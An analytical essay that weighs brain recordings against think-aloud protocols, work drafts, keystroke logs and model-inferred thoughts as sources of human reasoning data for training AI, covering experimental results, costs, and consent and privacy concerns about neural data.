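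The team then repeated the work with the Human Connectome Project's task of comparing pairs of shapes, describing the shapes in words to five models. Steering fixed about 80% of mistakes, and adding brain data to fine-tuning helped again. The original result is therefore less likely to have been peculiar to the ten people studied. However, the team chose ten of the twenty participants for fine-tuning based on how well steering had worked with their scans, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is.

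All of these problems have a correct answer that a program can check. The models also had to be weak enough to make mistakes on them, which excludes the strongest models available. The experiment is good evidence that recordings of people reasoning can help when added to a small set of correct answers. It doesn't show whether recordings of the malaria researcher would help where there are no correct answers.

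### Speech, reading and models made less brain-like

Most other experiments used recordings of people understanding language. Moussa and colleagues brain-tuned three families of speech model on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, and the models improved at a range of language tasks, particularly those that depend on meaning. Models trained on the same audio without the recordings, or with recordings matched to the wrong parts of the stories, did not show the same improvement. These comparisons make the result better controlled than most.

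Speech models had a lot to gain from brain recordings, though, because they learn mainly from sound and tend to be poor at meaning, while the people in the scanner understood every sentence. A model already trained on much of the internet has less to gain from recordings of people listening to stories.

There is some evidence that text models benefit too. *Brain-informed fine-tuning for improved multilingual understanding in language models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025) used brain recordings of bilingual people reading stories in English and Chinese to fine-tune language models. The fine-tuned models beat the originals on most language tests, including some in languages the readers weren't fluent in. But the originals had no extra training of any kind, so this comparison doesn't show that the improvement came from the brain data.

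Merlin and Toneva took the opposite approach, using models they had trained to predict brain activity badly but words about as well as before. The text models were BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion adjustable values. They trained an added layer to predict a reader's fMRI scans from each model's activity, while training the rest of the model to make that prediction fail. The control models were trained the same way but with the scans in the wrong order, so their training didn't target anything related to the brain's response to the text.

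The team then compared the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. The less brain-like models did worse overall. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it narrowly missed statistical significance with one set of recordings and was inconsistent with the other. When the team averaged across models and recordings, none of the five areas showed a significant difference on its own.

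This experiment has a good shuffled control, but it doesn't show that adding brain data to an ordinary model would teach it anything new. A reader's brain responds to the meaning and grammar of a sentence, so training that removes everything in a model that helps to predict those responses will probably also remove some information about meaning and grammar. The model would then do worse on tests of meaning and grammar, even if it had learned all of that information from text.

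Merlin and Toneva did add brain data, and their brain-tuned models beat the controls in every setting. But the controls had gone through the process designed to remove information and the brain-tuned models had not, so the two differed in more than whether the scans matched the text. Models brain-tuned on shuffled scans would have been a fairer comparison. The brain-tuned models beat the original models, which a developer would otherwise use, in most settings and lost to them in others. The main results are win rates, which show how often one model did significantly better but not by how much.

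Brain-tuned models may learn something people share, rather than just the habits of the people in the scanner. In The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, researchers who promote brain-tuning write that the models can predict brain activity for new people and new stories. A model trained on other experts might therefore also predict the malaria researcher's brain response to a sentence, though that is still far from predicting which project she should choose.

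### EEG as a signal of approval or error

Donoso's proposals rely on people's reactions, and experiments with reactions are at an earlier stage. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), researchers trained a classifier to estimate from EEG how satisfied a person was with a computer-generated image. The system used those estimates to adjust its image generation while the person was looking at the images. The researchers aimed to help people who can't easily type or speak, such as those with ALS.

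The experiments showed that EEG can predict satisfaction, which Donoso's reward formula also needs. However, the brain signal guided the choice of images and did not train the image model, so the improvement would end when the person took off the cap. Any study of this kind also has to rule out the possibility that the classifier is detecting the visual cortex's response to the picture instead of approval. A bright or detailed picture produces a different response from a dull one, and people may prefer bright pictures, so that response alone could predict satisfaction. Researchers can test for this by giving a second classifier only the image and checking whether the EEG improves on its predictions.

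*Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) describes another system, which aims to detect misunderstandings by picking up the unspoken reaction "that's not what I meant" from brainwaves. An AI system could then notice its mistake and try again. *Bientôt, une IA qui "sentira" notre opinion via notre cerveau?* (Pieuvre, 2026) attributes what appears to be the same system to the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, whose researchers hope it will help AI move from obeying commands to recognising intentions. Like Donoso's penalty on doubtful steps, even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that something was wrong.

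Detectors also raise false alarms, which become more of a problem as a system improves. *When a brain interface should undo a command* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) explains this using an experiment by Weger and colleagues. They recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of ten people with epilepsy playing a simple racing game, and trained a detector to reverse unwanted lane changes. For two of the participants, the detector corrected moves live.

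Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong moves but also wrongly flags 5% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 moves are wrong, it fixes 160 and spoils 40, a net gain of 120. If only 40 are wrong, it fixes 32 and spoils 48, so the player would do better without it.

Training tolerates false alarms better than an undo button does, because random ones mostly average out, but the same arithmetic applies to the data. Once a model makes mistakes in only 4% of its reasoning steps, 60% of this detector's alarms would be false. As the easy mistakes disappeared, developers would need more and more recordings to learn from the remaining alarms.

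Companies are already selling brain signals for training AI. Zander Labs' *Aligned Machines* calls human cognition "AI's missing training modality" and advertises an EEG headset for recording people during real-world tasks. The company says these recordings can supply training data and rewards for robots, self-driving cars and personal assistants. Its partner Encord, which supplies training data to AI developers, promotes brain-labelled data for robots. These are vendors' claims, which the companies could test by training the same robot on the same demonstrations with and without the brain labels and comparing how many mistakes each version makes.

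### Does a model's written reasoning match the brain?

If models already reasoned as people do, their internal activity while writing a chain of thought might match the brain activity of a person working on the same problem. Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues tested this in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* (2026), using fMRI recordings of 32 people playing six Atari-style video games. They gave models frames from each person's game, then measured how well the models' internal activity predicted that person's brain activity in held-out parts of the recording.

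One of the models, Qwen3.5, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its activity had an average correlation with the players' brain activity of r = 0.012 at the end of the reasoning and r = 0.031 at the final answer. A correlation of 0 means no match and 1 means a perfect match. The lower correlation at the end of the reasoning seems to be evidence against the idea that a chain of thought resembles human thinking.

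However, the first figure uses only the last token of the reasoning. When Oota and colleagues averaged the model's activity over all its reasoning, the correlation rose to 0.036, slightly above the figure for the answer. So the difference may be due more to where they measured than to how the model reasons.

The comparison is also odd because the team's instructions allowed the model up to 800 tokens of reasoning about each moment, while the scanner took one image every two seconds. Nobody playing a video game thinks several hundred words in two seconds. A person choosing a malaria project over a few minutes might have thoughts closer to what a model writes, but an experiment with a video game can't test that.

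*Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us*, a summary of another gameplay study, describes a more informative test, in which researchers made the models act immediately, without written reasoning. The models then solved far fewer levels, but the best one predicted players' brain activity almost as well as before. Brain-tuning a model to match recordings more closely may therefore not improve the part of it that does the reasoning.

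### What a correlation of 0.03 can support

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, which is about 0.1% for r = 0.031 and about 0.014% for r = 0.012. These figures are low partly because they are averages over the whole cortex, including areas that have little to do with the game, and partly because fMRI is noisy. In the deduction experiment, Xiao and colleagues estimated that even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.30.

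A small correlation can still reflect a real effect. When the same 32 people provide both measurements, differences between individuals cancel out, so a small but consistent gap can be statistically significant. Oota and colleagues report p = 0.032 for the gap between reasoning and answer. Calculating back from that p-value gives a plausible range of about 0.002 to 0.036 for the true difference, so it might be close to zero.

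The team's broader comparisons are better supported. A general vision-language model given instructions about the game reached a correlation of r = 0.047, compared with 0.013 for EMPA, a program that builds explicit theories of a game's rules. Large models still had an advantage over EMPA after the team corrected for the tendency of successive brain images to resemble each other. Prompts that contained scrambled words, or asked only about colours or the layout of the scene, gave correlations of 0.029 or less. So the models' activity shares some information with the players' brains, and part of that overlap depends on prompting the models about the game.

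This doesn't show what the shared information is. A model and a player's brain may both respond when the screen fills with enemies, whether or not either is planning anything. The team also didn't remove the effects of button presses from the scans, so they don't treat matches in motor areas as direct evidence of planning. Two models can also get nearly the same score for different reasons. A model trained to operate software reached r = 0.045, almost the same as the general model, but its match with the brain relied much more on instructions to choose an action, and instructions to reason added nothing further.

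Better-looking figures can have the same weakness. Xiao and colleagues report that language models accounted for about 76% of the variation that any model could be expected to explain in the brain's reasoning areas. Most of that came from distinguishing between the two types of problem. Within each type, the figure fell to about 27%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of roughly 0.08.

Correlations like these are useful for choosing which model or layer to study, but they can't show that a model reasons like a person, or that making it more brain-like would improve its decisions. Finding that out requires training the model and measuring what it can do.

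### A checklist for the next result

Five checks would catch most of the problems in these experiments.

Real recordings should beat the same recordings in shuffled order, which would show that the brain's response to each problem matters. They should also beat artificial noise, a comparison that shows how much of the gain comes from the extra training procedure. A shuffled control usually shows this too, but a noise control can't replace the shuffled one. The comparison model should train on the same text and answers, because stories and logic problems are useful training data even without brain recordings. The result should hold for people whose recordings the researchers didn't use in training. At least one test should use a task with no verifier, since the proposal is meant to help with such tasks.

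| Check | Xiao and colleagues | Moussa and colleagues | Merlin and Toneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats shuffled recordings | Not shown | Yes | Yes for the less brain-like models, but no matched control for brain-tuning |
| Beats artificial noise | Yes, though noise helped too | Covered by the shuffled control | Covered for the less brain-like models only |
| Same text for the comparison model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
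| Holds for other people | Partly: a second group, with selected participants | Yes for predicting brain activity | Partly: similar results from two groups of readers |
| Task with no verifier | No | No | No |

The improvement that Negi and colleagues found over the original models doesn't pass the first three checks by itself. The EEG study of images comes closest to passing the last check, because no program can decide whether somebody likes a picture. But the person can say whether they like it, and the study didn't train a model that works without the EEG. None of these experiments has trained a model on brain data and then tested it on an open-ended task such as choosing a research project.

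Such a test would take a lot of expert time even after the recording was finished. Xiao and colleagues could detect a gain of 2.2 points because a program generated and marked thousands of problems. For malaria projects, experts would have to read pairs of recommendations, one from a model trained on real recordings and one from a model trained on shuffled ones, without knowing which was which. If the brain-trained model won 52.2% of the time, reliably telling that from a coin flip would take about 4,000 comparisons. At 20 minutes each, the experts would spend more than 1,300 hours reading, about as long as the 667 recording sessions would take. A gain of 13 points would need only about 110 comparisons, so a small trial could detect an effect that large but would probably miss one of the size these experiments usually produce.

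## Comparing brain recordings with cheaper sources of reasoning traces

Even if a trial found that real recordings beat shuffled ones, the same money might have bought better data from another source. Donoso borrows a test from Mineault and colleagues, under which brain data is worth collecting if it becomes cheaper than behavioural data or contains information that behaviour can't reveal. Behaviour here means anything a person says, writes, clicks or looks at.

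Mineault and colleagues express the first condition in bits per dollar. They surveyed how quickly decoders extract information from different devices and compared the results with Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second for behaviour in general.

| Device and task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Electrodes inside the skull, speech | 8.7–13.3 |
| fMRI, text | 7.0 |
| EEG, spelling | 1.3 |
| EEG, looking at flickering targets | 16.9 |
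| Near-infrared, choosing among three options | 0.08 |

Implants reach the benchmark, and fMRI comes within a factor of two. The high EEG figure is misleading because that system works only when the person stares at one of several flickering targets, so it captures only answers the person chooses to give. Mineault and colleagues think fMRI costs too much per hour for large-scale collection and would use it mainly to show that an idea works.

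The second condition is harder to settle with a survey. Mineault and colleagues consider moral judgement promising, but they cite a study that fine-tuned language models on fMRI recordings of moral decisions and found no benefit. They suspect it had too little data.

### Thinking aloud

The simplest alternative to a scanner is a microphone. In the think-aloud method, an experimenter would give the malaria researcher her folder of evidence and ask her to say whatever goes through her mind while she works. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out a theory of when such reports are reliable. They assume that people can report what they are paying attention to, which stays briefly in short-term memory, but not processes that never reach attention. They distinguish three levels of report:

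- **Level 1:** She says words that are already in her mind, such as "1.8 plus 4.9".
- **Level 2:** She puts something into words that wasn't verbal, such as a mental picture of a flooded village.
- **Level 3:** She explains herself, or reports something she wouldn't normally notice, such as why she prefers one project.

Ericsson and Simon expected the first two levels to leave her thinking largely unchanged and the third to alter it, because the third would make her produce information the task didn't require. They also trusted reports made during a task more than answers to general questions afterwards. If an experimenter asks, "Did you consider the weather?", she can say yes whether or not she did, but she could hardly mention unprompted that the last field study failed in the rainy season without thinking of it.

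Later experiments mostly support the theory. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did (r = −0.03), while describing or explaining their thoughts helped them do better. Both slowed people down. The average may not apply to every kind of task, since some experiments have found that talking interferes with solving insight problems, where the answer tends to come all at once.

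Psychologists treat the effect of explaining as contamination because they want to study natural thought, but a developer might welcome it. If explaining her choice makes the malaria researcher choose better, the resulting trace could be more useful for training than an accurate record of what she would have thought in silence.

Until recently, the think-aloud method was hard to use on a large scale because someone had to transcribe and code every recording. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated both steps. In the study, 640 people thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Software prompted anyone who went quiet. A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a map of the options the player had tried, including the dead ends.

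This produced 4,947 usable traces. Coding them by hand would have taken about 816 hours, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it in under two hours for $74. Its maps agreed with human coders' maps somewhat less well than those agreed with each other. Participants earned $6.35 for a session that typically lasted 34 minutes, plus 10 cents for each problem solved, so each usable trace cost about 90 cents before the recruitment platform's fees.

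People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for people who worked in silence, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking aloud also took about 6% longer. The bigger problem was that people often said nothing relevant, which was the main reason Wurgaft and colleagues discarded nearly a quarter of the trials. Paid experts might talk more but would be more expensive.

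### What spoken reasoning adds

The best argument for recording thought was that several ways of thinking can lead to the same choice. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this argument with speech in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*. They used recordings of 72 people who thought aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote small programs to explain each person's choices, first from the choices alone and then with the spoken reasoning added. The researchers then tested how well each set of programs predicted ten choices that the language model hadn't seen.

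The programs based on speech predicted better on average, and did so for 60% of the participants. Spoken reasoning can therefore supply some of the information that choices leave out, without a scanner. Xie and colleagues also report that for 69% of participants, adding speech changed which type of program fitted best. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because picking at random among the three main types each time would have changed the type for about two-thirds of the participants anyway.

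A larger comparison covers problems closer to the malaria researcher's. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 human think-aloud traces with 192,000 traces from 18 models. When people got a problem wrong, their traces became less coherent and contained more remarks about what they did and didn't know. Models' traces were still highly coherent when they were wrong. As problems became less well defined and harder to check, people monitored their own reasoning more, while models did so less.

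If this holds for expert decisions, a spoken trace could provide some evidence about whether its conclusion is right, which it must do to help with checking. But Li and colleagues had to decide which answers were wrong before they could find the pattern, and nobody can do that yet for the malaria researcher's choice.

Recordings of people reasoning aloud are the main shortage. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) reports that no suitable large public dataset of spoken reasoning existed, so its researchers rewrote written examples to sound like speech. Developers who want experts thinking aloud about open-ended problems would probably have to make their own recordings, as they would with brain data.

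### When people misreport their reasons

The usual objection to relying on what people say is that they often don't know why they made a decision. Nisbett and Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own studies, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

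They also describe an earlier experiment by Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and participants had to tie them together. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. When asked how they had thought of it, most didn't mention the hint, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Some participants had first seen a useless hint, and all of them credited that hint instead.

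Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their decisions by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would. In one study, students who read a disturbing passage from a novel said that certain details made it more upsetting. Students who read the passage without those details predicted that including them would have almost the same effects, but the details made no measurable difference.

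This is strong evidence against asking the malaria researcher, after two weeks, why she chose the diagnostic test. It is weaker evidence about thinking aloud, because the shoppers and Maier's participants explained themselves afterwards. Ericsson and Simon argue that people gave inaccurate reports because they were asked about things they had never attended to and had to guess. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

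People report their own reasoning more accurately when they are weighing things they can see. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* asked people how much each feature of the options had mattered to them, then compared their answers with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the whole method they had used, two to three times the proportion expected by chance. Decision scientists had predicted less self-knowledge.

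The malaria researcher could therefore probably say how much she cared about cost, speed and risk, but she might not notice that she had favoured the diagnostic test because it came last in the folder. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests that some of these blind spots come from not paying attention to one's own thinking, and that training might reduce them. It proposes testing whether the weights people report become more accurate after training. If the training worked, it might improve an expert's traces for much less than a scanner costs.

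### Does a brain recording avoid the problem?

A brain recording doesn't depend on what the researcher believes about herself, but the decoder used to interpret it might. To build a decoder that detects when she is worried about cost, developers need examples of people worrying about cost. The obvious way to find them is to ask people what they are thinking, so mistakes in their answers could carry over into the decoder.

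Almost all the shoppers wrongly denied that position mattered, so training on more reports wouldn't average out this mistake the way it would random ones. A decoder trained on their explanations would learn to label the recordings with the same wrong reasons, which would be much more expensive than using the explanations directly.

Developers can avoid self-reports by training the decoder on something they control or observe, such as the odds in Donoso's card games or a person's later change of mind. Some brain responses also occur without awareness. Donoso cites research in which rewards that people couldn't consciously see, and so couldn't have mentioned while thinking aloud, still affected how hard they tried, an effect that involved the ventral striatum.

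But their effort revealed it, just as the shoppers' choices revealed the effect of position. Nisbett and Wilson needed only a table and four pairs of stockings to detect that effect. A developer who wants to know whether the order of the items in the folder influences experts can shuffle them and count the experts' choices. Hidden influences are therefore a weaker argument for brain data than they seem, because behavioural experiments can find many of them.

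Such experiments can't easily show whether an influence affected one particular decision. The stocking study found an effect across 52 people but couldn't identify which of them would have chosen differently if the pairs had been in another order. The malaria researcher makes her choice only once. If a recording could show that the order of the folder swayed that choice, it would pass the second half of the test. That would require a reliable signal from a single decision, whereas most brain studies average over many trials or people.

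The same question applies to Donoso's other methods, which record reactions to a model's reasoning. The researcher could press a button when a step seems doubtful, which takes about a second. To add anything, EEG would have to detect useful doubts she didn't notice or didn't bother to report. Developers could test this by checking whether EEG predicts faulty steps better than the button alone.

### Buying records of people at work

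AI companies already spend heavily on experts' knowledge. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruitment company's guide, cites an estimate from *Time* that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data from people. The guide gives pay rates from $15 an hour for basic labelling to more than $500 for some specialists.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report whose title means "Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", describes the experience of a writer using the name Katya who did this work. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up, which led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data and whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. She and several hundred others spent hours on each task, making up a request for a chatbot, writing an ideal answer, and then listing the criteria that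 made it ideal.

Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through the company each week. If each worked for one hour, they would work three times as many hours in a week as Conduit has recorded in total. But they mostly write down their conclusions. For example, an ideal answer about malaria projects would leave out the week the writer spent on the wrong project.

Drafts and version histories keep some of what a finished text leaves out. If the malaria researcher wrote her proposal in a shared document, its history might contain a deleted paragraph arguing for the field study and a colleague's comment about the weather. Software projects and Wikipedia have long public histories like this. Organisations hold many more in private, and there is a market for them. *The One-Year-Old Startup Notching Data Deals For Model Makers* (Mascarenhas) describes Protege, a company that connects AI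 developers with organisations that produce data in the course of their work. These records cost little because the thinking has already happened, and they can cover two weeks as easily as 90 minutes, but they contain only the thoughts that somebody typed.

Some companies record their employees' computer work. In April 2026, Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with some screenshots, to train AI agents. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) calls the programme the Model Capability Initiative. According to Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), Meta wanted its models to get better at using things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. *bossware is recording every keystroke*, a newsletter article, says that Meta paused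 the programme in June. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) notes that accounts conflict over whether Meta ever trained a model on the data.

A keystroke log could show that the malaria researcher typed "field study", stopped for 40 seconds and deleted it, but not whether she had remembered the rainy season or answered the phone during the pause.

Recordings of everyday activity have the clearest prices. PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product* describes a medical student in Nigeria who earns $15 an hour for filming his chores, and an apprentice in Chicago who sold recordings of his phone calls for 50 cents a minute. *The 12 Oddly Specific Things Big AI Is Paying For* reports that one AI company wanted 200,000 hours of people doing housework, at going rates of $10 to $40 an hour.

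| Record | Published price per hour | What it might show about the malaria decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written answers | $45 and up for copywriters, over $500 for some specialists | A tidy justification |
| Crowd workers thinking aloud | About $12 | Nothing, unless they know about malaria |
| Phone calls | $30 | An argument with a colleague |
| Video of housework | $10–40 | Nothing |
| Drafts and keystrokes | No standard price | Deleted options and pauses |

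Eye tracking would also show which pages of the folder she reread before changing her mind. Mineault and colleagues describe related work with pictures, in which people clicked on the parts that helped them recognise an object. Vision models trained to focus on the same parts relied less on fragile details and were harder to fool. Their internal activity also matched recordings of single neurons more closely, even though the training used only clicks. In other work, people's judgements about which pictures are most alike helped models learn from fewer examples. Marblestone hoped for this kind of benefit from brain data, but at least for pictures, people can provide some of it without having their brains recorded.

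### Letting a model fill in the thoughts

Developers can also ask a model to guess the thinking behind existing text. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats a text as the compressed result of thoughts that the writer left out. One model reads the text and writes plausible thoughts between its passages. A second model then trains on the text with those thoughts included.

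Ruan and colleagues tested this with a small model, TinyLlama, and a limited supply of mathematical web pages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the missing thoughts.

| Training text | Score on MATH, a set of competition problems |
|---|---|
| The original pages | 5.7% |
| Pages paraphrased as step-by-step reasoning | 19.4% |
| Original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% |

Part of the gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge, since it was a much stronger model than TinyLlama. Ruan and colleagues therefore also had TinyLlama write its own thoughts, after a little initial training on examples. In each round, TinyLlama generated several candidate thoughts for each passage and was then trained on a selection weighted towards those that best explained the text. It kept improving for at least three rounds. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) later found that inserting inferred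 thoughts improves a model's prediction of new text more than simple rephrasing does, but it also raises the concern that a stronger generator may account for some of the benefit.

The selection step shows where the method could go wrong. In simplified form, each candidate thought gets a weight of

w ∝ p(Z) × p(X | Z)

where p(Z) is how plausible the thought was beforehand and p(X | Z) is how likely the text would be if the writer had that thought. The malaria researcher's paper opens by saying that malaria needs better diagnostics. One candidate is that clinics often misdiagnose malaria, which might give that opening a probability of 20%. Another is that the rainy season ruins field studies, which might give it 1%. If both were equally plausible beforehand, the first gets about 95% of the weight. The second is what actually changed her mind.

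In mathematics, a plausible guess at a missing step is often right, because the steps have to follow from each other. But the researcher's decision depended on a failed study that her paper never mentions, so her reasoning can't be recovered from the paper.

Inferred thoughts also tend to be too neat. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared real students' spoken reasoning with a model's attempts to continue it, and its subtitle describes the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". Training on such traces could strengthen the tendency Li and colleagues found in models to stay coherent while being wrong.

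Real recordings could help correct this. Ruan and colleagues' method needs only a small set of examples to start from, so a developer could use a few hundred genuine traces to teach a model what experts' unwritten thoughts are like. A small collection would then influence a much larger body of text. The same approach would work with spoken traces as well as decoded ones, and for now the spoken ones contain far fewer words that a decoder made up.

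### Reasoning learned without human traces

A more basic objection is that models may not need examples of human reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model learned to write longer chains of thought, check its own work and go back when it was stuck. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

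Humans still influenced R1-Zero's reasoning, because its pretraining text included many explanations of how people solved problems. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, its main release, DeepSeek added training on a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning.

Human examples can even limit how good a system becomes. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and became much stronger than the AlphaGo that had started from human games. DeepMind also trained a comparable network on expert games, which predicted experts' moves better but lost to the self-taught one. Rewarding a model for predicting an expert's brain activity might have the same effect, making the model more like the expert rather than better at the task.

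Models have improved a lot on checkable problems since then. Li and colleagues mention a proof of Navier–Stokes blowup, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Commercial developers combine many kinds of training, so results like this don't show how far a model could get without human examples. But such results make it hard to argue that models need recordings of mathematicians' brains.

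But these successes depend on being able to check the answers. Ruan and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has mostly improved reasoning in mathematics and code, where rewards are verifiable. Human reasoning might also be a poor template for choosing between malaria projects, but developers don't have an obviously better one.

Even then, models may already have much of what they need. Li and colleagues worked out the order in which successful traces used different kinds of reasoning, and instructed models to follow it. For a dilemma, the model first had to identify the competing positions, then think of ways to resolve them, then work out where each would lead. This raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and by 18.8 points on dilemmas, though weaker models got worse. What counts as an accurate answer to a dilemma is debatable,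 but if a paragraph of instructions can improve a model's judgement this much, developers should try that before recording brain activity.

### The cost of an hour of expert reasoning

Thinking aloud is the closest alternative to brain recording because it can use the same experts and problems. The earlier estimate for brain recording was based on two-hour sessions for 90-minute problems, with experts paid $150 an hour. If thinking aloud slowed experts by 6%, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' study, the same problem would take about 96 minutes. With ten minutes added for instructions, each decision would cost about $265. Automatic coding, at the rates in that study, would add less than a dollar.

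The next table gives the cost of capturing what an expert would think in one hour of silent work. The break-even figure is how many times as useful an hour of brain data must be, compared with an hour of spoken reasoning, to justify its higher cost.

| | Cost per hour of reasoning | Break-even | Decisions for $551,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | $177 | 1 | About 2,070 |
| EEG, rented | $551 | 3.1 | 667 |
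| fMRI, rented | $1,447 | 8.2 | 254 |

A developer who bought an EEG system for 1,000 hours of recording would pay about $317 an hour, which lowers the break-even figure to 1.8. The expert's pay affects this figure even more. The next table uses the lowest and highest rates that Lu gives.

| Pay per hour | EEG break-even | fMRI break-even |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 20 | 70 |
| $150 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| $500 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

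Donoso thinks EEG would add little to the cost of a rating session. That is plausible for specialists who are paid $500 an hour and whose employer already owns the headsets, but not for the much larger number of people who label data for $15 an hour.

Brain data does worse if a developer counts bits per dollar, as Mineault and colleagues suggest. If the expert talks half the time, at the 13 bits a second estimated for English conversation, thinking aloud yields about 130 bits per dollar. At the rates in Mineault and colleagues' survey, fMRI would yield about 17 and EEG about 9. Both figures are generous, because the rates come from decoding pictures, sentences or letters that the experimenters had chosen or the participants had deliberately spelled out, and nobody can yet decode an expert's private reasoning that quickly.

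Some bits are more useful than others, and a break-even figure of 3.1 may be easier to reach than it sounds. Having 3.1 times as much spoken data is about 1.6 doublings. If each doubling of training data adds one percentage point to a model's score, EEG would have to add 1.6 points more than the same number of hours of speech, and fMRI would have to add three points more.

Developers could measure this by adding a think-aloud group to the trial of malaria recommendations. Since talking would disturb the EEG signal, one group of experts would work in silence with EEG and another would think aloud. Developers would spend the same amount on each group, train a separate model on each group's data, and have other experts compare the results. Xiao and colleagues compared brain data with correct answers alone, so their gain of 2.2 points doesn't show whether the scans were worth more than asking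 the same ten people to explain their deductions.

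## Consent, privacy and misuse

Recording an hour of an expert's reasoning with EEG would cost $551, which covers her time and the equipment. The developer also needs her consent, and she can't give informed consent to a recording that nobody can fully read. The malaria researcher can delete a sentence about a colleague's mistake from a memo before handing it over, but she can't remove such a detail from two hours of EEG voltages.

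### How a recording differs from a page of text

People have much less control over their brain activity than over their words. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* describes Nancy Smith, a paralysed woman with an implant who played simple tunes by imagining pressing the keys of an on-screen piano. The system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play, so the piano seemed to her to play itself. In unpublished work, researchers at the implant maker Synchron found they could detect a user's mistake slightly before the user noticed it. Neither user could have decided to withhold these signals, although both signals came from simple, deliberate tasks and are very different from a private opinion.

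People have some defences. Tang and colleagues found that listeners could spoil the output of the fMRI decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Kunz and colleagues tested a lock that kept a speech implant's decoder from producing text until the user silently said a keyword. Neither helps the malaria researcher much. She can't name animals while weighing three projects, and a lock on the decoder doesn't protect her if the developer keeps the raw recording.

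Recordings can also identify people. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study from Korea University in which a program picked out the right person from resting EEG 88.4% of the time. The study had only 17 people, so guessing would have been right about 6% of the time, and finding one person among a million would be far harder. In *Functional connectome fingerprinting* (2015), Finn and colleagues matched fMRI scans of 126 people at rest on two different days with more than 90% accuracy. The frontal and parietal networks distinguished people best, and a developer would most want to record these networks during hard thinking.

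Deleting names doesn't make a recording anonymous. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues at Duke University imagine a headband company that trains a model on its customers' EEG and on a public archive of epilepsy patients. If the company could tell that one of its customers was also in the archive, it would learn that that customer had taken part in an epilepsy study. Nobody has shown this with the large models they discuss, but researchers have done it with smaller models trained on brain scans and EEG.

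A recording may also reveal more in the future than it does now. Temple University Hospital holds seizure recordings from more than 14,000 patients, collected in the early 2000s. For years such data were useful mainly for detecting seizures, because a model could learn only what doctors had labelled. Developers have since used the collection to train brain foundation models, which learn general patterns of brain activity from unlabelled recordings and can then be used for many tasks. Emotiv, a company that sells EEG headsets and works in neuromarketing, trained one on the collection and its own data. Patients who agreed to epilepsy research could hardly have foreseen that. Donoso counts such reuse as an advantage, but the person recorded has to agree to uses that don't exist yet.

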